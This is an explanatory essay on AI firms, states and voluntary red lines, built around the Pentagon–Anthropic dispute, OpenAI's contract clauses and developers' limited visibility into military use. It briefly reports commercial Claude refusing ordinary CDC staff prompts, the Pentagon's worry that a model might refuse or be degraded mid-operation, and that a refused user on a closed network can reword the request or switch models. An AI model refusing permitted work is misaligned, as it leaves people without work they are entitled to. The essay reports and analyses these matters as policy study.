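# Whether Voluntary Principles and Red Lines Can Constrain Power Asymmetries Between AI Firms and States

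## Companies, governments and the promises between them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, summarise thousands of documents or carry out a long task with little supervision. They include Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Governments buy from these companies and also have power over them, since they can regulate, investigate or exclude them. The companies have some power too, because so few of them can build such a model that an agency that relies on one may struggle to replace it.

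Few laws yet settle what companies or governments may do with AI. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a comment for the University of Oxford, Rosen argues that US law leaves significant gaps on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that companies such as Anthropic have tried to set limits in these areas through the terms on which they supply their models. Those terms, along with the pledges companies make at summits and in policy documents, partly fill the role that legislation has in other industries. Each side will keep such commitments only while it has a reason to or the other side can enforce them.

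### How a government obtains a frontier model

The simplest route is a contract with the developer. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since that year also calls itself the Department of War) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office [CDAO], 2025). The ceiling is the most the department may spend under each contract, and actual spending can be far lower.

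Agencies can also get models through intermediaries. A cloud provider offers developers' models on its own servers, where an agency with an account can use them. An integrator builds a model into a larger product, alongside the agency's data and other software. A model often reaches an agency through both. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), US agencies were to get Claude inside a system from Palantir, a data-analysis company that mainly serves governments and militaries. The system was accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold Secret information, and ran on Amazon's cloud, so there were two companies between Anthropic and the analysts using Claude.

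Much of the appeal of going through an intermediary is that it already has accreditation. Anthropic's own Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed history of the company's government work. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner platforms, and defence contractors sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had made with its help. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing office, to supply all three branches of government.

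A single department can use several of these routes at once. When CDAO announced the direct awards, it also listed an Army workspace that gave military commands access to a range of models, and data platforms with models already built in, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for battlefield analysis. The route affects how limits on use are applied, because each one involves different signatories. For the Pentagon's work on partner platforms, it was the partners who agreed to Anthropic's restrictions, so those restrictions had to be passed on through a chain of contracts to the people using the model.

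### Usage policies, red lines and other promises

A usage policy lists what a customer agrees not to do with a model. Developers also limit their models by training them to decline certain requests and by running software that watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. A usage policy cannot cause such refusals, because it binds the people who accept it and does not change the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

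Policies also vary by customer. The version for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Most entries in a usage policy are negotiable in this way. A red line is a use that a company says it will not permit for any customer.

Anthropic's two red lines are the best-known example. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. On weapons, he argued mainly that current models are too unreliable. He conceded that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence and offered to work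 with the Pentagon on making the models more dependable. Anthropic could therefore allow autonomous weapons one day without contradicting itself, which would be much harder to do for surveillance.

OpenAI has drawn similar lines. In principles published in July 2026, the company said that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As Rosen points out, though, neither company's agreement with the Pentagon bars the mass surveillance of foreigners.

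The Pentagon objects to suppliers drawing such lines at all. It wants contracts to allow "any lawful use", meaning that the government may use a model for anything the law allows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the Pentagon's position: the department, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Anthropic has answered that its exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and leave operational decisions to the military. Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. A company that rules out a whole category of use is not commanding any operation, but it is removing an option that commanders would otherwise have had.

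This disagreement led to a dispute that supplies much of the evidence on red lines. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to lift every restriction on Claude, and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier. He issued the finding on 3 March under two procurement statutes. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under one statute in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other on 25 September (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In November, Foretek (2026)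 reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposes Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear that case.

Red lines are one kind of voluntary commitment, which is any public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. Many such promises limit the company's own conduct but not its customers'. At the end of November 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that each new model would get six extra weeks of calibration before it moves on to training on large datasets. The measure runs until January, when the company will review it internally and may extend it, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian report that draws on the news agency AFP. An inclusion pledge is a voluntary commitment to make AI work for underserved languages, regions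 and groups, or to study its use in them. The New Delhi commitments, from the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, are an example.

A global red line is a proposed international prohibition on some AI use or behaviour that would bind states, companies or both. It would apply whoever supplied the model, whereas a company's red line covers only that company's models, so a government it refuses can go to a competitor. GPD's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) observed after the New Delhi summit that no universally agreed global red line exists. Participants there were still discussing which uses such lines should cover and which international forum might take them up.

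### Who holds power over whom

Power between two parties is asymmetric when one can harm the other, or do without it, far more easily than the reverse. The imbalance between AI companies and states runs in both directions.

A state has power over a firm through its laws, its purchasing and its capacity to coerce. Rosen describes a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days, which changed the terms for every developer that wanted military work. A government can also quickly close its purchasing routes to a firm. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* reports that on the day Hegseth announced the designation, the General Services Administration removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, a federal platform for AI tools, and from its main catalogue of approved suppliers,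 and ended the government-wide agreement of the previous August. Hegseth had also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

Courts can check this power, and the California ruling did so. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had to win only one of the two cases to leave contractors who rely on Anthropic's models at legal risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials filed a brief urging the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no company can honour a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may bring a designation. The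 brief supports one side of the lawsuit, though its signatories had served under both parties.

Firms gain power over states when states depend on them. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as calling Claude the military's "single most widely deployed AI system". Press reports suggested that the Pentagon was relying on Claude extensively in its war with Iran in the same weeks that it announced it would drop Anthropic, Claude's developer. The Pentagon emphasized this dependence in court. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and that the appeals court found this fear reasonable even without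 hostile intent by Anthropic.

It is less clear how deep the dependence went. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and he gave the department six months to switch. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September, officials expected the last classified work to leave Claude the following month. Seven months is a long time for a military at war to keep running software from a company it has called a security risk, but it is short enough to suggest that no single developer was irreplaceable. Leaving Anthropic does little to reduce the department's reliance on AI developers as a group, however, because it still has only a handful of comparable ones to choose from.

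The leading states and firms hold power over everyone else. Alais calls the current arrangement "governance by procurement" because contracts between a government and a company decide questions such as whether AI may be used for mass surveillance. Most countries are party to neither the contracts nor the talks. Allies are exposed too. Rosen writes that Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, and asks who would bear the cost if Washington required its partners to remove them.

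Poland's deal for Palantir's Maven is an example of buying from this position. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter that relays press reports, describes a five-year deal worth about $300 million, signed in November 2026. The Polish defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that no European provider could offer the same capabilities. Keeping the servers addresses concerns about where the data is held, but it doesn't settle who will update the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave early. By saying that no European provider could match Maven, the minister conceded that Poland had a weak outside option (what a party is left with if a negotiation fails). France either had a better alternative or was more willing to accept a lesser one. In June it said that its domestic intelligence service would replace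 Palantir with a French supplier.

### What it would mean for a promise to constrain

A promise constrains a party if that party acts differently because of it, but this is hard to show. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not been a barrier to the military's adoption of its models. He meant this as reassurance, but it could also mean that the restrictions had never stopped anything the Pentagon wanted to do. They may also have deterred requests, which would leave no trace. Better evidence would be a contract that a company turned down or a product that it delayed because of a promise.

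The company also has to keep its promise under pressure, whether from a government's threats, lost revenue or a competitor with looser terms. Anthropic kept its two red lines in February 2026 and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Alais notes that the Pentagon had signed with OpenAI within hours, on terms with apparently similar safeguards. Anthropic's decision is good evidence of how it behaves under pressure, but we can infer very little from it about what the Pentagon has since done with other companies' models.

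Someone, preferably an outsider, must be able to check whether the parties are keeping the promise. This is difficult with military contracts because the terms may not be public. When Rosen wrote about OpenAI's agreement, its full scope was uncertain because neither side had released the contract. The use itself can also be hard to observe. Anthropic, for example, cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

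Finally, a constraint should not depend on the goodwill of the party it binds. Alais argues that rights which rest on an executive's goodwill are really discretions, because the executive can withdraw them. Anthropic's six-week delay is open to this objection, since the company chose the period and will judge the results itself. For a red line, the test applies to both the company and its customer, because the company has to keep insisting on the restriction and the customer has to obey it where the company cannot monitor its use.

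Governments' promises about their own conduct deserve the same test. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems before deployment, but it is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. "Any lawful use" is a similarly weak safeguard because it forbids only what the law already forbids. Amodei complained that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, since the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's life.

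## Use restrictions in military AI contracts

### From the 2025 contracts to the refusal

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon published the contract they signed in July 2025, one of the four with a $200 million ceiling. The fullest account, *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the commentator thezvi (2026), relies partly on unnamed sources. By this account, the contract expressly prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the decision to strike, and it had no clause allowing all lawful use. Amodei has also written that the two uses were never part of Anthropic's contracts with the department. Hegseth, who later fought these limits, was already defense secretary when his department signed the contract.

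Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and began to scrutinise Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). He later told a podcast that he had found 25 pages of restrictions and wondered whether anyone had read them before signing. In a transcript of the interview published in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), Michael says he called the company in and told it that the department would use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

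Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum made this demand a rule for every supplier. The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). As a result, according to Defense One (2026), a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a stricter one written for AI.

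*Anthropic and the Department of War* (thezvi, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until 5pm Eastern time on Friday, February 27, 2026 to accept new contract terms. The negotiators had already settled most of the text. One remaining dispute was over human oversight. According to Michael, the department had offered to affirm that it would ensure human oversight and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words let the department drop the safeguard whenever it decided it was not appropriate.

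The other dispute was over data analysis. According to thezvi, Anthropic offered late in the talks to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main US statute on intelligence wiretaps, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The department was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on this analysis. If this account is right, the talks failed over something much narrower than "mass surveillance" suggests. Michael's account of the breakdown centres instead on missile defence.

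In public, the Pentagon denied wanting either of the disputed uses. *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (borzou, 2026) reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If so, a clause ruling out such surveillance should not have prevented anything the department wanted to do. But the department also objected on principle to a supplier writing such a clause, and it may not have counted the analysis of purchased data as surveillance.

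Amodei refused on 26 February, the day before the deadline. He wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" and that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other, because designating Anthropic a supply chain risk would treat it as a danger, while using the Defense Production Act to remove the safeguards would treat Claude as essential. He also promised to help move the military's work to another provider. Emails between Amodei and Michael that became public in court at the end of June broadly support this account. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, a report for The Next Web, found that Amodei held to the same two limits throughout the exchange, while the Pentagon kept asking for all lawful uses.

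### Who should decide how the military uses a model

Michael argues for the government that when the Pentagon buys an aircraft from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer does not tell it where to fly. This comparison reflects a serious argument about accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and commanders answer to both for what they order, while nobody elected Anthropic's board. The department also needs to know that a tool will work during an operation, and Michael said that he wanted a partner who would not "wig out in the middle".

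Restrictions also add up when a military has many suppliers. CDR Salamander, who planned around other countries' limits on their troops while serving with the NATO-led force in Kabul, describes a district with 2,500 soldiers, only 100 of whom could go on combat missions. A military using several AI models, each with its own list of exclusions, could face the same difficulty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to accept the Pentagon's view of operations. He told his staff in March that they might think one strike good and another bad but did not get to weigh in, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*.

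Anthropic accepts that the military makes operational decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation and that the department was free to choose contractors who shared its vision. He claimed only that Anthropic may decide what it sells. thezvi adds that use restrictions like Anthropic's are ordinary in defence contracts, but gives no examples.

The aircraft comparison fits the exception for autonomous weapons better than the one for surveillance. Manufacturers do limit how their aircraft may be flown, for safety, and Anthropic similarly argues that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, the worry is that the models would do the job well, so the company is relying on its own moral judgement about a practice that the law may permit. That judgement is a good reason for the company to refuse the work, but it gives the company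 no authority over others.

The government's appeal to democracy has a gap too. The Pentagon is only one part of an elected government, and Congress had not decided either question. Its contribution before the deadline was a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy argues that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the legal boundaries of AI in war or surveillance. "Any lawful use" therefore has democratic backing only where a law addresses the use in question. Where there is no such law, an official decides. That official has a better claim to speak for voters than a company does, but a much weaker one than Congress has when it passes a law.

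Anthropic was entitled to refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose the contract, and the Pentagon was entitled to buy from another supplier. It is harder to say whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing, a question the courts have since had to consider.

### What Anthropic's terms ruled out

The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic refused to allow. On 20 November 2026, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk because its terms barred "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development" (interview relayed by Freedom Bunker, 2026). Either ban would go far beyond the two exceptions Anthropic has always described.

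Both have some basis in Anthropic's published documents. An old policy forbids businesses to use the company's products to covertly track, target or surveil individuals, and gives battlefield management applications as an example. It lists prohibited business uses in a separate section, a layout the company dropped in June 2024, according to Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024). Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* says the company may allow selected government customers to analyse foreign intelligence, but that the ban on "the design or use of weapons" remains. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party record of the company's terms, has a similar clause against producing, modifying or designing weapons.

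None of these documents is the Pentagon's contract, however, and by February Anthropic had given up every restriction except the two. The military's use of Claude is also hard to reconcile with a ban on battlefield management. Amodei listed operational planning among its uses, and thezvi wrote that Palantir's Maven, the battlefield analysis system, depended entirely on Claude. Michael's description in November probably fits the contract he says he opened in August 2025, but it does not fit the offer the Pentagon turned down.

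Michael's argument is stronger when applied to contractors. He asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and the two exceptions do not resolve his concern. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its products, including customers who get Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller. An engineering firm with an ordinary commercial account that designs missiles for the Pentagon would come under the weapons clause, even if Anthropic had exempted the Pentagon itself. It is unclear whether Anthropic's February offer would have covered such firms.

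Missile defence is the hardest case for Anthropic's weapons exception. Michael says he asked the company about two situations. In one, a drone swarm approaches a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI picks out the decoys and aims a laser. In the other, the military has two minutes (90 seconds in his March account) to shoot down a Chinese hypersonic missile from space. By his account, Anthropic thought it could work something out for the drones but told him to call the company in the missile case. He says 20 people heard this and the company has since denied it.

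The exception covers such systems whichever account of the conversation is right, because an automatic interceptor selects and engages its targets with no human involved. Michael's argument that the risk is low when the target is an incoming missile in space is reasonable, but it supports an exemption for defensive systems, which would not be hard to write. thezvi thought the negotiators had probably found acceptable language on weapons before the talks collapsed.

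### OpenAI's agreement and the deals of May 2026

OpenAI opened its own negotiations on the Wednesday of the deadline week and signed on the Friday. The next day it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. After criticism, it announced additional wording on 2 March. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the standard of use but none of the contract clauses.

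| | Anthropic's position, February 2026 | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, as amended 2 March | Eight companies, 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Military use with two exceptions | "all lawful purposes" | Unchanged | "lawful operational use" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | No clause published |
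| Purchased personal data | Amodei's main example of what the exception covers | Not mentioned | Named in a ban on deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring | No clause published |
| Autonomous weapons | None without a human in the loop, at present | Barred where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Unchanged | No clause published |
| High-stakes decisions | No exception | Barred where the same rules require a human to approve them | Unchanged | No clause published |
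| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | Must follow listed laws and directives | The department's own agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement | No clause published |

OpenAI announced its red lines as flat prohibitions, but the contract clauses it published are conditional. Under the announced red line, its technology will not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract prohibits this only where another rule already requires human control. The clause adds to existing law by making a violation a breach of contract as well.

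OpenAI says the government could not loosen the contract by changing the rules later, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today. Almost all the legal opinions that thezvi had seen disagreed. The published text supports OpenAI only in the sentence about testing, which cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and most readers would take this to mean whatever the policy is when the weapon is used.

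OpenAI relies more heavily on how it supplies the model. The Pentagon gets it only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The company argues that its contract therefore excludes fully autonomous weapons, because they would need "edge" deployment, with the model running on the drone or missile itself. However, cloud-only access would not stop a model on a server from choosing a drone's target. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If that is right, a limit on where the model runs is a weak substitute for a limit on what it may decide. Anthropic reportedly thought the cloud-only term made no difference, since a model of this size would be in the cloud anyway.

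The March amendment is the strongest published term in any of these agreements. It prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whose comments thezvi quotes, welcomed it for going beyond current law. The amendment also undercuts the Pentagon's stated principle. Days after refusing to let Anthropic rule out the bulk analysis of Americans' data, the department accepted a clause from OpenAI that, on its face, forbids much of that analysis. Officials may have thought the clause described what they already did, since it begins with what the department "understands" the limit to mean. Or they may have objected more to Anthropic than to the restriction.

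Carson then set out how a hostile government lawyer would get round the amendment. The clause cites FISA, where "surveillance" has a technical meaning. On his summary, that meaning covers intercepting communications, so the analysis of lawfully purchased records would fall outside it. "Tracking" and "monitoring" imply following someone over time, so a single search would be neither. Carson argued that the wording would not stop the department from reading the clause this way, though he did not predict that it would do so.

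OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to make its terms available to every developer, but outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies got anything similar. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Warren complained that the department had given Congress no details of the May agreements beyond the lawful-use standard (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). She asked for the full text of all eight and asked whether they were identical and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February and May. She also asked how xAI's February contract differed from its later one, and why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. The only public term for Google and xAI is therefore the Pentagon's lawful-use standard. Unpublished safeguards may exist, but nobody outside the agreements can rely on them.

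### What "lawful" leaves open

On both of Anthropic's exceptions, the law forbids less than most people would expect.

Warren cites the Congressional Research Service as saying that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main control is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy dating from 2012, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a looser standard than human control, since a commander could exercise judgment when switching a system on and leave each shot to the machine. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approvals a new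 weapon needs and a working group to oversee the process. The experts Breaking Defense consulted saw no major new limits in the revision.

The directive is therefore a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. It can delay or stop a bad weapon, and the testing it requires is valuable, but a weapon that passes is allowed. The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract applies only where the department's policy requires human control. If the policy requires only an appropriate level of judgement, a lawyer could argue that the clause never applies.

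The policy is also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. A new edition of the military's targeting doctrine was approved in April without public disclosure. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes future systems in which AI, rather than a human as at present, starts an action and a human monitors it. It also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the Pentagon was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.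 But if department policy changes to allow such systems, a contract that follows the policy would allow them too.

The surveillance gap Amodei complained of is that the authorities can buy records they would generally need a warrant to demand from a phone company. In his statement, he notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns and that members of both parties in Congress object to the practice. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. According to Carson, intelligence agencies do not regard analyzing such data as surveillance.

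The two sides could have meant different things by "mass domestic surveillance," which has no settled definition in US law. When Parnell called it illegal, he may have meant the interception of calls and messages, while Amodei was thinking of purchased records. The presidential memorandum does not resolve the question, because it forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and so depends on the same law.

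### One search under each wording

Suppose a Pentagon office that is not part of an intelligence agency lawfully buys a year of phone location records for the whole population of Tulsa, Oklahoma. An analyst asks the model to list every phone that was at a certain mosque and later travelled to New York, a request adapted from one of Carson's examples.

Anthropic's exception would rule out this search because it covers a whole city, sorts people by where they worship and automatically combines purchased records, which is almost exactly what Amodei described. A search for one named suspect's phone in the same records would be harder to classify, because it is not obviously "mass" surveillance and Anthropic has not published a definition of the term.

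Under "any lawful use", the analyst may run the search unless another law forbids it. One might, because a search that singles out worshippers could raise constitutional problems that a search for visitors to a shopping centre would not. But the contract itself adds no restriction, and the people in the records are unlikely to learn of the search and challenge it.

OpenAI's original wording would probably allow it too. The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" applies to private information, and the department could say that records anyone can buy are not private or that a search with a stated purpose is not unconstrained. The contract also cites directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose for intelligence activities. If the work counts as one, the analyst would have to write down a purpose, such as a suspected link to a group abroad. That record would have some value, but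 everyone else who visited the mosque would still be on the list.

The March amendment changes the answer on any ordinary reading, because the office would be deliberately using commercially acquired personal information to find out where Americans had been. Carson's first loophole looks weak here. If analysing purchased data could never be surveillance, the words about commercially acquired information would have very little effect, and lawyers generally avoid readings that make part of a clause redundant. His second loophole is stronger, since a single search aimed at nobody in particular is arguably neither tracking nor monitoring. That defence would fail if the analyst repeated the search every week to see who was new on the list.

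The amendment's reliance on intent is also a problem. If the office had bought the records to track foreign visitors, and Americans appeared in the results by chance, it could say it was not deliberately surveilling those Americans. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

The published standard in the May agreements, "lawful operational use", gives the same result as "any lawful use", so a Google or xAI model could run the search unless an undisclosed clause prevents it. For OpenAI's model, the answer depends on whether the March wording is still in force. OpenAI's July principles suggest that the company thinks its contracts still rule out mass domestic surveillance, but the principles do not make clear whether a single search counts as mass surveillance.

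### Termination as the remedy

An analyst might still run the search even if the contract forbids it. Duffy points out that OpenAI addressed such violations in its own Q&A, where it wrote that it "could terminate" the contract, as with any other, if the government violated the terms, and that it did not expect this to happen. Duffy grants that the technical limits OpenAI negotiated are "not insignificant", but argues that a company can only enforce the contract by walking away. She notes that Anthropic had counted on being free to do so, but its refusal led to a government-wide ban and a supply chain risk designation. She concludes that every safety commitment in a military contract is only as trustworthy as the government's willingness to respect it.

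The parallel is not exact, because Anthropic refused to accept new terms rather than ending its contract over a breach. A company that could show that the Pentagon had broken a signed agreement would have a stronger case in court and probably more sympathy in Congress. But it would still have to expect retaliation, which is enough to make its managers hesitate.

OpenAI's best reply is that it does not need to rely on termination, because its safety software can make the model refuse the search before a breach occurs, and its staff are there to notice anything that gets through. This is a real advantage over a clause that works only after a breach, but it depends on the right to refuse lawful requests. thezvi reports that people on both sides of the Anthropic talks believed a contract for all lawful use would make it illegal to build a model that deliberately refuses lawful requests, unless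 the contract said otherwise. OpenAI says that it keeps full control over its safety software, but it has not published the clause that gives it this control.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 weakens both defences. It orders national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Ending a contract on short notice would prevent use. A software update that made the model refuse a new category of request could count as degrading it. OpenAI's safeguards can survive under this policy if the government approves of them, but then the department has a say in the safeguards meant to restrain it. The memorandum also tells agencies to terminate, as far as the law permits, contracts with companies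 that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The government can therefore also use termination, which OpenAI described as its own protection, against OpenAI.

Civilian contracts include milder remedies. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may throttle or suspend customers' access as well as terminate it. Throttling or suspension would be more useful than termination because a company could respond to one bad search without ending the whole relationship, but the memorandum is meant to prevent exactly these measures. Damages would not help much either, because the company loses no money when an analyst misuses its model, and the people in the location records, who do lose something, are not parties to the contract.

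Termination is also slow when the supplier acts responsibly. On 26 February, Amodei promised to keep Claude available for as long as the military required. He repeated the offer a week later in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), at nominal cost and with support from engineers. This was decent during a war, but it meant the Pentagon could lose its supplier without immediately losing the model, which removed most of the pressure a withdrawal might have applied. By May the department had agreements with eight companies, so losing any one of them would have mattered even less.

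A clause may still have an effect inside the department. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official who wants to run a forbidden search has to find a lawyer who will approve it. Carson thinks that intelligence work always depends on people acting in good faith, that they usually have, and that Congress must watch for the times when they do not. A conscientious lawyer can cite the March amendment as grounds for refusing, but if a lawyer is determined to approve the search, the amendment offers little protection except OpenAI's threat to leave. OpenAI can make that threat only if it finds out about the search.

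## Whether a company can see how its model is used

A developer can learn of a forbidden search on its ordinary commercial service in several ways, because customers' requests pass through systems it controls. But militaries often want the model inside a network that outsiders cannot reach, or inside a product run by another company. In either case, the developer can see much less.

### What survives on a closed network

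Trained refusals hold up better than other safeguards because they are part of the model itself, so they work just as well on a network with no outside connection or inside an integrator's software. But they don't help the company see how its model is used. If Claude refuses a request on a classified network, Anthropic doesn't find out, and the user can reword the request or try another model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use. They can therefore reject one that refuses too many requests.

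Filters are programs, separate from the model, that score requests and answers as they pass. Some can also block a request or alert a reviewer. They protect only the copies of a model that are connected to them. Claude Gov's filter is more limited than commercial Claude's. It gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Only the government and its contractors, whom the restrictions are supposed to bind, could act on a high score.

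A usage log lets a reviewer look back over months of requests. But a log of classified work is itself classified and stays on the classified network, so Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. Even on an unclassified system, if an integrator's software sends the requests, the developer may see only calls from one business customer and not learn which analyst made them or why. The integrator knows more, but it has little incentive to report a government customer it wants to keep.

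Staff with security clearances can work where the company's ordinary systems cannot reach, but a clearance gives them access only to the information their assignment requires. An engineer who noticed a forbidden search could discuss it only with people cleared for the same material, and the executives deciding whether to end the contract may not be among them.

An audit right would allow the company, or an inspector it trusts, to examine the customer's records. The contract clauses OpenAI has published contain no such right. If an agency uses the model through an integrator, the developer could audit the integrator but not the agency, unless the agency had agreed to the same clause. An inspector with a security clearance could examine a classified system, but the public would probably learn little about the result.

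Governments have a good reason to resist much of this. In the memorandum that justified Anthropic's designation, Emil Michael argued that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered, in an appeal filing reported by Newsday, that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified networks. That helps rebut Michael's argument, but a company with no access to a model also cannot check whether anyone is respecting its red lines. A company could receive risk scores without any power to change the model, but even those could reveal something about the military's work.

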